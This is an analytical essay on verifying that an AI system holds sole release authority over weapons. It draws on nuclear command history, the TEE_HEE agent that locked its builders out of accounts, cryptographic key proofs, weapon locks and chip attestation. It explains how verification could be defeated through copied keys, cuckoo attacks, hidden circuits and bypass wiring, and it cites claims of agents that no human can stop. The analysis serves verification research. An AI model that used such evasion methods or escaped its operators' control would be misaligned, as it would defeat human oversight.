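Perimeter needed equipment such as a radio bunker, special rockets and receivers on the missiles, and its builders had to test it. On 13 November 1984 they launched a communications rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, 40 minutes apart, but did not recognise them as evidence of a second command path because, according to Blair, they looked like an unremarkable test.

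A fallback controller that responded to silence alone would be easier to set off than Perimeter, which also checks for explosions. A rival that jammed the disclosed system's radio links could trigger the fallback unintentionally, and would then face a controller whose code it had never seen.

The AI could also be the fallback. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that the United States may need an automated strategic response system based on AI, because its leaders have less and less time to detect an attack and respond. If such a system took over only when human leaders could not act, those leaders would keep release authority the rest of the time, so the system would not have sole control. A rival would still learn something about how the United States would retaliate if the system were disclosed and attested.

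### Orders issued in advance

A commander who already has his orders doesn't need a working link to headquarters when war begins. President Eisenhower gave American commanders such orders for nuclear weapons, a practice historians call predelegation. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reconstructs the main decisions. In 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1957 he approved broader guidelines, and in late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. President Kennedy left these in force, and President Johnson approved "basically the same" instructions in March 1964.

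According to a summary that an adviser wrote for Johnson in 1964, later published by the National Security Archive, the instructions let commanders act without consulting the president only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. In other cases they had to make every effort to reach him first, unless doing so risked the loss of their command. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas and a commander could not reach the president, he could use nuclear weapons against the attackers, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. The authority lasted only until it was possible to communicate with the president or his successor (Burr, 2001).

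Advance authority can spread beyond the people who first receive it. Eisenhower did not want his commanders to pass it on to subordinates without specific presidential approval. But Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific from Hawaii, regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day, and he reportedly delegated his authority to the next level of command for similar breaks in communication. American ships and bases in the western Pacific often had such breaks, so the number of controllers in the region may have changed with radio conditions.

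If commanders can already fire their weapons, this kind of command path needs only a document and a few people who have read it. Eisenhower said that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. A 1957 draft authorisation, described in The President and the Bomb's *“Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons” (Draft)*, required commanders to report any use to the president at once, but such a report would create a record only after the weapons had gone off.

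Burr finds that the existence of the instructions stayed secret until the early 1980s, more than twenty years after Eisenhower approved them, and that the government released the text only in 2001. Even then it withheld parts, apparently because a defence official objected that they related to current war plans. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* describes a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States in which the commander cannot reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the censor has removed what he should do next. When the first documents appeared in 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited sources who said that some elements of advance authority still existed.

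Britain acknowledges that it has such orders but keeps their contents secret. A new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear missile submarines. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only if he concludes that an attack has destroyed the government. His orders may be to retaliate, to hold back or to use his own judgement, among other possibilities. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

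These "letters of last resort" are useful only because a British submarine crew can fire without a code from shore. The crew can therefore launch regardless of what the letter says. Destroying the letters would remove the crew's instructions but not its physical ability to fire. A host state that wanted its AI to have exclusive control would have to remove that ability as well.

A recent war may provide an example with conventional weapons. In March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader and most of its senior leadership, Iranian forces attacked several Gulf states. Their targets included a port in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. When Al Jazeera asked about the attack on Oman, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that it "was not our choice". *‘Not our choice’*, a report by Mishra for the Hindustan Times, quotes him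 as saying that the military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance.

News organisations reported the remark widely, but it is one official's explanation of an attack that embarrassed his government. As NOA's *Ministri i Jashtëm iranian* (2026) points out, he may have been trying to reduce tensions with the Gulf states. In the same interview he said the country's leaders had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets, which suggests they could still reach at least some of their forces.

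If Araghchi was right, forces followed orders issued in advance by people who had since died, and carried out an attack that the surviving government did not want. Otherwise, the government used the possibility of such orders as an excuse. A host state could make the same excuse after a surprise attack, and the verifier would struggle to disprove it.

### When a weapon loses contact

Some weapons carry a fallback controller on board. The radio link to a drone often fails, so its designers have to program a response, which engineers call lost-link behaviour. The drone may circle until the link returns, fly back to its base, land, or continue its mission.

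A drone that continues its mission after losing contact doesn't always have a second controller. If the disclosed system ordered an attack on a particular bridge and the drone loses contact on the way, it can carry out the attack on the original order. But if its software lets it choose and attack a target that nobody ordered it to attack after hearing nothing for ten minutes, the onboard program has release authority whenever the link is down for that long, and the host state could give it that authority by turning off a transmitter.

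This route requires less than any other because it needs no additional people, links or keys, and the computing is already on the weapon. The main trace is in the weapon's software and settings, although the drone's behaviour would also reveal it if the link were cut during a test. Operators can usually change the settings before each mission, so checking one drone on one day would show little about the rest of the fleet.

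The safest setting for the commitment is that drones never attack without a fresh order. But a rival could then stop the drones from attacking by jamming them, so a host state that expects jamming has a strong military reason to choose a different setting.

### Surviving a first strike

Fear of losing contact has shaped nuclear command as a whole. If a state can give orders from only one place, an enemy may be tempted to destroy that place first to prevent retaliation. Strategists call this a decapitating strike. Eisenhower's instructions were meant to ensure a response if an attack on Washington killed the president, and Perimeter had much the same purpose in Moscow.

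The United States also built other physical routes for orders. Cortino and Murphy describe command posts in fixed buildings, in vehicles and on aircraft, including the E-6B, from which the president's orders can reach the nuclear forces. In 1961 the Air Force developed the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a device carried on a long-range missile that would broadcast launch codes if leaders could not transmit orders any other way. Perimeter's communications rockets had the same purpose but were part of a mostly automatic system.

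Extra command posts improve a state's chance of still being able to give orders after a surprise attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 90% chance of destroying any given post, independently of the others. A state with one post then has a 10% chance of still being able to give orders, compared with 41% for five posts and 65% for ten. A host state that put its only commander in a single bunker would give up most of that protection.

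A state could gain some protection against failure by running identical copies of the disclosed system at several sites. If every copy attested to the same code, the forces would still obey only one program. The verifier would have more to check, since each site would have its own machine, keys and links. The copies would also share any flaw in the code, so a bug or false report that caused one copy to err might affect them all. And if an attack cut the sites off from each other, one copy might order a strike while another held back. To guard against such failures, a careful planner would want a backup that ran on something other than the disclosed code.

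American planners already have to balance two demands, which Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. The military must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and must never launch by accident or without presidential authority. Adding command paths helps with "always" but creates more ways for "never" to fail. According to the National Security Archive, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, feared in 1963 that a commander with predelegated authority might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated predelegation instructions.

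A government that fears a coup might choose differently, because it has reason to keep release authority in very few hands. But giving one AI sole control of its forces would be a severe form of "never" for any state, and the states whose arrangements are best known have been unwilling to go that far with weapons they relied on to survive an attack.

### Why keep a deterrent secret?

A backup that guarantees retaliation should deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who told Blair about Perimeter, thought it "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret for this reason, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Moscow kept it secret anyway. The American public learned of Perimeter from Blair's 1993 article, nine years after the test, and Ryabikhin dates the first confirmation by the head of Russia's missile forces to 2011. Thompson says that George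 Shultz, the American secretary of state when Perimeter entered service, was never told about it.

States can have reasons other than deceiving rivals for hiding their backup systems. Thompson gives three explanations for the Soviet government's silence about Perimeter. The government was secretive by habit. It feared that the United States would find a way to disable, trick or destroy the system. And it had built Perimeter partly to restrain its own leaders, who might otherwise feel forced to launch within minutes of a radar warning that could be false. A leader who trusted Perimeter could wait to see if the attack was real, even if the United States didn't know the system existed.

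*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) supports the explanation based on countermeasures. It argues that a state does best to conceal a military capability that is hard to replace and that an enemy could counter cheaply once it knew how. East German intelligence sources alleged that in the early 1980s the United States had a secret programme, CANOPY WING, to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. If they were right, Moscow had good reason to say little about its communications.

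The same reasoning may explain why the United States publicised one of its backups. For much of the Cold War it kept an airborne command post flying around the clock and, as Thompson notes, told the Soviet Union about it as a deterrent. An aircraft that is always moving is hard to destroy even if the enemy knows it exists.

Military advantage explains the secrecy about Eisenhower's instructions less well. Disclosing them would have warned Moscow that killing the president would not prevent retaliation, and would have given it little to jam or destroy. Burr reports that John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, expected the instructions to leak and feared that allied governments would then try to restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces.

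Domestic politics mattered too. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, although he had approved updated instructions that March. His adviser McGeorge Bundy urged him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

States have therefore hidden command paths even where disclosure might have deterred an attack, but often they were also, or even mainly, hiding them from audiences other than the rival. This is partly encouraging for a verifier, because none of these governments had been offered anything in return for openness, whereas a host state would disclose its command system to get something from its rival. It would still have to worry about allies and voters, and it would have to tell a potential enemy where its command posts are and how its orders travel, which is what an enemy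 planning a decapitating strike would most want to know.

Secrecy within a government makes verification harder. According to Thompson, the Soviet leadership did not even tell its own arms negotiators about Perimeter. Green and Long describe a similar problem in the United States, where strict access rules leave very few people with a full picture of the country's secret capabilities. A host state's delegates might therefore sincerely but wrongly assure the verifier that the disclosed system is the only one.

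## Has an AI's sole control of anything been proved before?

The closest known attempt to prove that an AI had sole control of something involved a Twitter account. Team members from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research group Flashbots, built an AI agent called TEE_HEE and tried to show that nobody else, including themselves, could post from its account. The agent also had its own wallet on Ethereum, a public payment ledger that many independent computers maintain. It went live on 29 October 2024, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*.

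Nous Research explains the motive with the example of Truth Terminal, a popular AI account whose operators had to copy the AI's output and post it by hand. Followers had to trust that the operators hadn't written the posts themselves. A promise to forget the password wouldn't have helped, because nobody can check that a person has forgotten something. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. A host state would start from a similar position, because its generals already know how to give orders.

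### Why the wallet was easy

Anyone who can sign with an Ethereum wallet's private key can spend what is in it, and no one else can. To give TEE_HEE sole control of a wallet, its builders therefore needed only a key that no human had ever seen. They ran the program inside a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor, where it generated the key and never sent it out. They published the source code, so anyone could check that the program did this and that the attestation matched the code.

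Nobody had held the key before, so the builders did not have to take it from anyone. They also had no influence over the computers that maintain Ethereum, which reject any payment without a valid signature.

This half of the experiment has since become routine. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a commercial service that generates and stores signing keys in trusted execution environments. Its customers' software can request signatures but never handles the keys.

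### Why the account was hard

A Twitter account has several ways in besides its password, and the builders knew the password at the start. The program had to shut them out of an account they already controlled. It did so in these steps:

1. The builders gave the program the login details of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that lets users have no recovery option. The program checked that the account had none, then replaced its password with one it had generated itself.
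2. The program logged in to Twitter and changed that password in the same way.
3. It linked the Twitter account to the email account, so that only the program would receive a password-reset message.
4. It deleted any linked phone number, which the builders could have used to reset the password.
5. It disconnected all other apps and ended all open sessions, since an app with earlier permission could still post and a browser that was already logged in would not need the password.
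6. It obtained an access token, which let it post without using a browser.

After the program reset the Twitter account's password, it generated a signed attestation that included the account's name. The published code produced an attestation with that name only after the reset, so the attestation was evidence that the reset had happened. An attestation made before the reset would have shown that the right program was running, but not that it had locked the builders out. Including the name also stopped the builders from passing off an attestation for one account as proof about another.

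The builders may well have remembered the old password, but it no longer worked. A host state could do the same with its officers' launch codes. It would have to replace them, because it could not prove that everyone who knew them had forgotten them.

### What stayed outside the proof

The language model that wrote TEE_HEE's posts ran outside the trusted execution environment. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to model providers, and Nous Research says it relied on OpenRouter to run them faithfully. Anyone who controlled that service could have decided what the account posted without knowing its password. A military AI would have the same weakness if its launch keys were in a secure machine but its decisions came from a model running elsewhere.

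The operators could also cut the power, which would stop the agent from posting but would not let them post in its place. This ability would therefore not undermine a promise of restraint, though it would weaken a threat.

The program was also designed to print the account's login details in a log after seven days, so that the operators could recover the account or hand it to another AI. The signature on the launch-day attestation would still have been valid on the eighth day, when the AI's sole control had ended. A follower could learn of the time limit only by reading the code or the builders' announcement.

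Twitter kept power over the account. It decides which passwords and tokens to accept, and it can suspend an account or delete its posts. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, which describes a related Teleport experiment, notes that users can withdraw a program's access through Twitter's settings page. Cock.li's administrators could presumably also have taken over the mailbox and used it to reset the Twitter password, and the attestation could not rule this out. Nous Research suggests that platforms could run their login systems in attested environments too, which would narrow this gap, but only if the platforms chose to do it.

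### How far later work has closed the gaps

Researchers have made the most progress on the problem of the outside model. Grigor and colleagues, who describe the TEE_HEE prototype as "limited in scope", set out two remedies, one of which is to run the model inside a trusted execution environment that includes the graphics processors. They estimate that this makes the model at most about 1.3 times slower. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) lists running models confidentially among the existing uses of such environments. A host state that owned its model could run it this way.

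The other remedy is for agents that use a company's model over the internet. A third party, called a notary, helps set up the encrypted connection and signs a record of the exchange without being able to read it. The agent can then prove that a particular reply came from a particular company. This usually takes less than three times as long as a direct request. The record does not show which model the company ran, so the company still has to be trustworthy.

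Purely mathematical proofs that a model has run correctly would remove the need to trust hardware, but Grigor and colleagues estimate that such proofs multiply the work by 100 to 10,000. They think the method can handle only small and medium-sized models, about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

TEE_HEE also depended on one processor. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes Shade agents, which run in several independent trusted execution environments that must all sign a transaction, so an attacker who compromises only one can't authorize a payment. This protects well against an outsider who breaks into a single machine, but less well against a host state that owns all of them.

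Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, links an agent to its key more tightly by computing the agent's weights from the key. A public blockchain then checks the link every time the agent acts and rejects a substitute network. The agent ran for 2.36 days, and its operator restarted it twice. But it has only 416 weights, which are in effect random numbers fixed by the key, so training it to do anything useful would break the link. Anyone who copied the key could also recreate the agent exactly. Suzuki says the proof does not cover custody of the key, and the operator of a single machine can still halt or seize the agent.

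Sources disagree on whether anyone has closed the power gap. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) claims that agents in an experiment called Spore.fun already hold their own wallets and pay for their own computing, "with no human able to reach in and stop them". In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), Qu, Zhao and colleagues more cautiously call agents that sustain themselves without human involvement a "near-term possibility". Grigor and colleagues explicitly do not guarantee that a host will keep an agent running or deliver its messages on time, and leave full independence from the host to future work.

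An agent that rents computers around the world might become hard for any one owner to stop. A host state would be unlikely to let the commander of its forces run on rented foreign machines, so it would keep the ability to switch the system off.

### A copied secret leaves no trace

Even if engineers closed all these gaps, cryptography still couldn't prove that an AI has the only copy of a signing key. Suppose two host states each have an AI that signs launch orders. In the first state, the AI has the only copy of its key. In the second, an officer copied the key a year ago and locked the copy in a safe. Both AIs can produce a valid signature on any message the verifier sends. As long as the officer doesn't use the copy, the verifier receives the same replies from both states, so no test of the AI or its key can tell the two states apart.

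A state therefore cannot show afterwards that nobody copied a secret, so it has to arrange sole possession when it creates the key, as TEE_HEE's builders did with the wallet. The verifier would need an attestation that a known program generated the key in secure hardware, and grounds for believing that the program never reveals it. If the key has ever existed outside such hardware, the state has to replace it. A key that has always been in secure hardware is still only as safe as that hardware, because a host state that extracted it would have a perfect copy.

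Proving that someone can use a key freely is easier. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Complete Knowledge* because they were worried about vote selling. A briber can pay a voter to generate her voting key inside a trusted execution environment that signs ballots for only one candidate. Ordinary proofs that she knows the key don't expose the scheme, because she and the device can produce them together. The paper calls a key "encumbered" if a device or a group restricts its use like this. A proof of complete knowledge shows that the key is not encumbered.

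In the simpler method, the voter enters her key into a small attested program, which checks the key and signs a statement that it received it. Since she had to enter the key unencrypted, she could have read it. This works only if nobody can run one trusted execution environment inside another, because otherwise the outer one could enter the key without revealing it to her.

The other method uses a Bitcoin-mining machine and a standard proof of knowledge. The voter picks a random number r, receives a challenge c and replies with

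s = r + cx,

where x is her key. One reply does not reveal x, because r is secret. But if she answers a second challenge, c′, using the same r, anyone who sees both replies can calculate

x = (s − s′)/(c − c′),

where the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number. Kelkar and colleagues make her solve a timed puzzle that requires trying many challenges, and only a mining machine is fast enough to solve it. Such machines accept only unencrypted input, so whoever runs one can see two replies and work out the key. The researchers used an outdated miner that cost about $100. By their calculations, a cheat with 10,000 ordinary processors would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts.

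These methods prove that someone can use a key without restriction, but not that no one else can use it. Kelkar and colleagues say their proof guarantees only that "some entity" has complete knowledge of the key, and that entity can give away copies. A voter has good reason not to share a key that also controls her savings, but a head of state takes no comparable risk by giving a copy to a loyal general.

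A host state needs to prove nearly the opposite of complete knowledge. It wants to show that its launch key is encumbered, meaning that nobody can use it except through the disclosed system. If anyone produced a proof of complete knowledge for that key, the verifier would know that the key had been exposed outside the system. That proof would never expire, because exposure can't be undone, whereas evidence that a key is still secret can become out of date at any time.

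### One key, several decision-makers

Even if a verifier knew that a key had never left its secure hardware, it would still need to know who could make the hardware sign. In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) built a wallet platform that keeps keys in trusted execution environments and lets several people use them under agreed rules. For instance, an owner can rent out her wallet and be unable to use it herself until the rental ends. The public ledger shows only ordinary signatures, with no direct sign that someone other than the owner decided to sign.

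The researchers write a wallet's rules as a function Γ(P, m, st), which equals 1 if person P may have message m signed in state of affairs st, and 0 otherwise. If a host state used similar rules for its launch key, they could let the disclosed system sign orders at any time and let a general sign them once a war had begun. The launchers would then have two controllers, even though each launcher accepted only one key and that key had never left its hardware.

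The verifier could discover this arrangement by reading the program that guards the key, if the host state disclosed and attested that program as well as the AI. But Austgen and colleagues show that a person who identifies herself to the wallet with her own key can put that key under a second set of rules and share it with others without the wallet detecting it. In a military version, the guarding program might accept launch requests signed by the defence minister, but it could not tell whether the minister or someone else was using the minister's key. To prove exclusivity, the verifier would have to confirm that the program signs only orders that the disclosed system itself has decided to give.

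Austgen and colleagues recommend complete knowledge as a defence against their own platform, because it rules out hidden restrictions on a key. This defence doesn't help a host state, which needs the key to be restricted. The state's best option is to keep the restrictions and publish the rules, much as TEE_HEE's builders did.

### From a Twitter account to an arsenal

A host state could copy much of TEE_HEE's procedure. It could generate its launch keys inside the disclosed system's secure hardware, list every other way of giving orders, close each one, and only then produce an attestation that names the launchers. The list would be harder to complete than TEE_HEE's, because Twitter's settings page shows an account's connected apps and open sessions, while a military may have no complete list of its command paths.

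The proof would also have no third party to rely on. When TEE_HEE changed its password and ended all other sessions, Twitter's servers carried out the changes. Twitter had no obvious reason to leave the builders a secret way back in, and the builders couldn't reprogram its servers later. A host state, by contrast, designs, owns and maintains its launchers. If the disclosed system told a launcher to delete every other key, the launcher could report success but keep a key its manufacturer had hidden.

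Nous Research mentions a simpler arrangement for social media, in which the AI signs each post with its private key and readers treat only signed posts as the AI's. The AI doesn't need sole control of the account, because readers can ignore anything a human posts there. This does not work for weapons, because a missile does the same damage whether or not the disclosed system signed the launch order. The launcher would have to reject unsigned orders, and the verifier would need evidence of this from a source other than the state that built the launcher.

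## Can weapons be built to obey only one machine?

In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working without the right code. They are the closest existing thing to a launcher that obeys only one machine. But their designers wanted to stop unauthorized users, and the United States could always unlock the weapons itself.

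### Locks against allies

In late 1960 members of the United States Congress toured NATO bases in Europe where American nuclear weapons were ready for allied forces to use. American law required the United States to keep possession of the weapons until they were used. Congressman Chet Holifield described the bases in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), the transcript of a closed meeting with General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Allied aircraft sat on runways with American bombs aboard, and the Defense Department had left much of the guarding to the host nations, an arrangement Holifield called "just a token custody on our part".

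He worried about spies, saboteurs and a colonels' revolt in an unstable allied country. Harold Agnew, a scientific consultant on the tour, suggested putting an electronic device on each weapon, with Americans holding the master control. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted such devices on weapons that foreigners could reach, but objected to putting them on American ships because it thought they might cause needless delay there.

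President Kennedy went further. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four possible aims for a lock, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a single psychotic individual from using the weapon.
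2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make the weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that has seized it.

Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Some bombs that could not easily take this lock would instead get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner expected the equipment to protect against disturbed individuals and to deter soldiers from acting without authority. But he thought no lock could fully achieve the fourth aim until engineers developed a way for the weapon to destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

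The computer scientist Bellovin (2004) lists enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies among those the locks are meant to stop, but not the American government. He identifies allies as the original reason for the locks. Wiesner assured Kennedy in a memo that any level of command could hold the lock combinations. If necessary, the government could release them to the American custodian in the field. Doing so would return the weapons to their previous state of readiness.

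General Lemnitzer warned the committee that a hurried device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect" if an attack destroyed a headquarters or cut communications. He had some reason to worry, since the visitors had found that one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

A host state's generals would probably raise the same objection, but the American answer to it would defeat the commitment. If the state can release a code that lets its officers fire, it can give them release authority whenever it chooses. A verifier needs a lock that the state cannot undo, unlike the American locks, which their owner accepted because it could undo them.

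### Two governments and one missile

Britain and the United States found a way to lock a weapon so that one of its owners could not use it. From 1958 the United States supplied Britain with 60 Thor missiles. Royal Air Force crews manned the missiles and Americans maintained the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This Week in History*.

According to Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the British crew could start the countdown, but the missile would not launch until an American officer on the launch crew had turned his own key to arm the warhead. The British crew would receive its order from the prime minister through Bomber Command, and the American officer would get a separate coded order from the president through an American headquarters.

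Duncan Sandys, the British defence minister, told Parliament that launching a Thor missile required "a joint positive decision of both Governments", according to Hansard's *Guided Missiles Anglo-US Agreement*. In Hansard (1957), the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said that only British personnel would fire the missiles and called the American power over the warhead "negative control". Neither government could release a missile alone, so control belonged only to the two acting together. *A matter of joint decision* examines the Murphy–Dean Agreement of 1958, which set out how the two governments had to consult each other before deciding to use such weapons.

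A verifier could in principle ask for the Thor arrangement, with one of its officers holding a key at every launcher. If the keys worked as intended, neither a second controller nor the disclosed system could then fire without the verifier's consent. But a host state is unlikely to let its main rival veto its defence. The Thor arrangement also depended on trust between allies, because the American officer worked on a British base, where British troops could presumably have taken his key by force.

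### Orders that only one machine can sign

Digital signatures can restrict who can launch without giving the rival a veto. A secret key creates the signatures, and a public key checks them but cannot create them. A launcher can therefore store only the public key, which lets it check orders but would not let a thief forge them. Bellovin mentions a claim that Kennedy's 1962 order led the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, to invent this kind of cryptography.

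No state is known to have built such a system for a whole arsenal. A plausible design, assembled from existing techniques, would work like this:

1. The disclosed system generates a signing key inside attested hardware and never releases it. The verifier has to check this when the system creates the key, since a copied key leaves no trace.
2. Technicians load the matching public key into each launcher's firing computer, the small computer that sends the launch signal, and delete all other keys.
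3. Each firing computer attests to its software and to the list of keys it accepts.
4. Before a launch, the launcher sends the disclosed system a new random number. The disclosed system signs an order containing that number, the launcher's identity, the target and an expiry time.
5. The firing computer sends the launch signal only if the signature is valid, the random number is the one it sent and the order has not expired.
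6. The verifier challenges the machine in the bunker and the firing computers, and checks that the public key is the same at both ends.

In symbols, the disclosed system sends

σ = Sign_sk(w || a || n || t),

where sk is the signing key, w the launcher, a the action, n the random number and t the expiry time. The launcher checks σ with the public key.

The random number prevents officers from storing orders for later use. Without it, a general who obtained one signed order, perhaps during an exercise, could keep it and use it years later. He would have release authority without ever having held a key. The stored order would be a digital version of Eisenhower's advance instructions to his commanders, and the launchers would accept it.

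Sending a random number requires the launcher to transmit, which could reveal a submarine's position. Engineers could instead number the orders and have each launcher refuse any order numbered lower than the last one it obeyed. But an order the system signed but nobody sent would stay valid until the launcher obeyed a later one, so the general could still keep it in his safe. The expiry time would limit how long he could use it, unless the host state's technicians could set the launcher's clock back.

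Replacing keys is harder. If an attack destroyed the only machine that held the signing key, the launchers would become useless, as Lemnitzer feared. The host state would therefore want a way to install a new key. But anyone who can do that can install their own key, so the power to change keys amounts to the authority to release the weapons.

The Thor arrangement suggests a compromise. The firing computer could be built to accept a new key or new software only if both states had signed it. As verifier, the rival state could then veto changes to the lock but not launches. However, it might destroy the bunker and then refuse to sign a replacement. Running copies of the disclosed system at several sites would reduce this risk.

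### Proving what a small computer did

Attesting a launcher's memory shows which program it holds, but not whether the program ever runs. The firing computer could store the correct order-checking program and launch the missile with a different one. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes a design, first called VAPE and later APEX, that lets a cheap device prove that it ran a particular piece of code and that the code produced a particular result.

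The verifier sends a challenge and names the code it wants the device to run. A small hardware module then watches the processor and controls a single bit, called EXEC, which no software can change. The module sets EXEC to 1 when the code starts at its first instruction. It sets the bit back to 0 if another program interrupts the code, if execution leaves the code before its last instruction, or if anything alters the code, the result or the challenge before the device has finished its report. The device then computes

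H = HMAC(KDF(K, Chal), ER, OR, METADATA).

K is the device's secret key, and KDF combines it with the challenge Chal to make a key used only for this report. ER is the code, OR is its output, and METADATA includes the challenge and the EXEC bit. HMAC is a keyed checksum, so the verifier, who also knows K, can compute the value that an untampered run would produce and compare it with the one reported.

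De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues tested this on a fire alarm with a temperature and humidity sensor and a buzzer. One function read the sensor, and another switched the buzzer on for two seconds. The device could prove that it had run each function. The design added about 12% more logic circuitry to a chip that already supported attestation, and producing a report took at most about 0.9 seconds. The researchers used automated logic tools to prove that the hardware module enforces its rules.

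In a launcher, the firing circuit would take the place of the buzzer. During a test with a dummy missile, the firing computer could prove that it had run the agreed order-checking program and that this program had sent the launch signal. This would be better evidence than watching the launcher respond, because a launcher that obeyed some other program would look the same from outside.

A proof of execution shows that the agreed program did something, but not that only this program could do it. If a general's program launched the missile, the firing computer would fail to produce a proof, but the missile would already be in the air. The design therefore also needs a hardware rule that blocks every program except the order checker from the firing circuit. The proof also covers only what happens on the chip. It shows that the processor wrote a 1 to an address, but it would look the same if someone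 had cut the buzzer's wire or attached a second switch to it.

The 2019 design also has a practical drawback, because the code must run from start to finish without interruption. This is awkward for a computer with other urgent work, such as monitoring fuel or steering a drone. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes PEARTS, a system that removes this requirement. PEARTS runs on a commercial ARM processor alongside an unmodified operating system and lets other programs interrupt the code.

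PEARTS records interruptions to the protected code. When another program takes over, secure software restricts access to the protected code's memory and devices. If the other program tries to use them, the secure software logs the attempt but allows it, because blocking it might stop a critical task. It also logs the time and cause of every switch between programs. The verifier trusts the result only if the signature is valid, the log shows no interference and each interruption had an acceptable length.

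Logging interference is good enough for a thermometer, because its owner can throw away a suspicious reading. But if another program interfered with a launch, a log would tell the verifier too late. PEARTS could help during inspections, but a firing computer would have to block interference with the firing circuit, even if that sometimes delayed other tasks.

Both designs assume an attacker who controls the device's software but leaves its hardware alone. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the code in read-only memory, induce faults in the hardware or extract its secrets through physical access, and that the processor works as specified. They also leave the verifier to check that the code has no bugs. Joia Neto and colleagues likewise leave physical attacks to separate protections against tampering. These assumptions are reasonable for a fire alarm that hackers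 might attack over a network, but not for a launcher whose owner could tamper with the hardware.

### The wrong device answers

An inspector standing beside a launcher may receive a correct attestation that came from a different computer. *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) calls this the cuckoo attack. Malicious software on the local machine forwards the user's challenge to another machine, which the attacker controls and which has a genuine security chip. That machine sends back a signed reply, which the user mistakes for the local machine's. The signature is valid, so checking the cryptography more carefully does not help.

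A host state could keep 1,000 compliant firing computers in a warehouse and have each launcher forward its challenges there. Parno considered remedies such as a label on the machine that identifies its chip's key, or a dedicated port wired directly to the chip. Both assume an honest manufacturer, but the host state could print any label and run the port's wires anywhere.

The verifier could time the reply. A signal to a warehouse 30 kilometres away and back takes at least 0.2 milliseconds. A report that takes 0.9 seconds to compute would hide that delay, so the firing computer would need to prove it held the right key in a separate, much faster exchange. Inspectors could also disconnect the launcher's cables and test it in a room that blocks radio signals. These measures would rule out a reply from the warehouse, but not one from a second computer a few centimetres away inside the same launcher.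 Somebody would have to open the launcher and trace its wires to find that computer.

A weapon's wiring matters even if the right computer answers the attestation check. A rocket motor ignites when it receives a suitable electrical pulse, whatever the source. A technician could create a second command path by connecting a battery and a switch to the igniter, without touching the firing computer or its list of keys. The attestation and every proof of execution would still be correct.

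Designers can make a lock harder to bypass by putting it deep inside the weapon. Wiesner recommended building future locks into the weapon's electronics, and Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing a lock to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". The same approach might work for a guided missile whose warhead cannot arm without the missile's main computer, but it would do little for an artillery shell, which a gun crew can fire without a computer.

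### Looking inside the chip

The manufacturer could also hide a second key in the chip itself by adding a few circuits that make the firing computer accept a secret number as a valid signature. The attestation would not reveal these circuits, because it measures software and is produced by the chip itself.

Inspectors can look for such circuits by comparing a chip with its design files. Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this method on four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. (Smaller numbers mean finer and generally newer technology.) One team introduced small differences between the chips and their design files. The other photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to search for mismatches. It found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28 nanometre chip. The software also raised about 500 false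 alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small building blocks of a chip.

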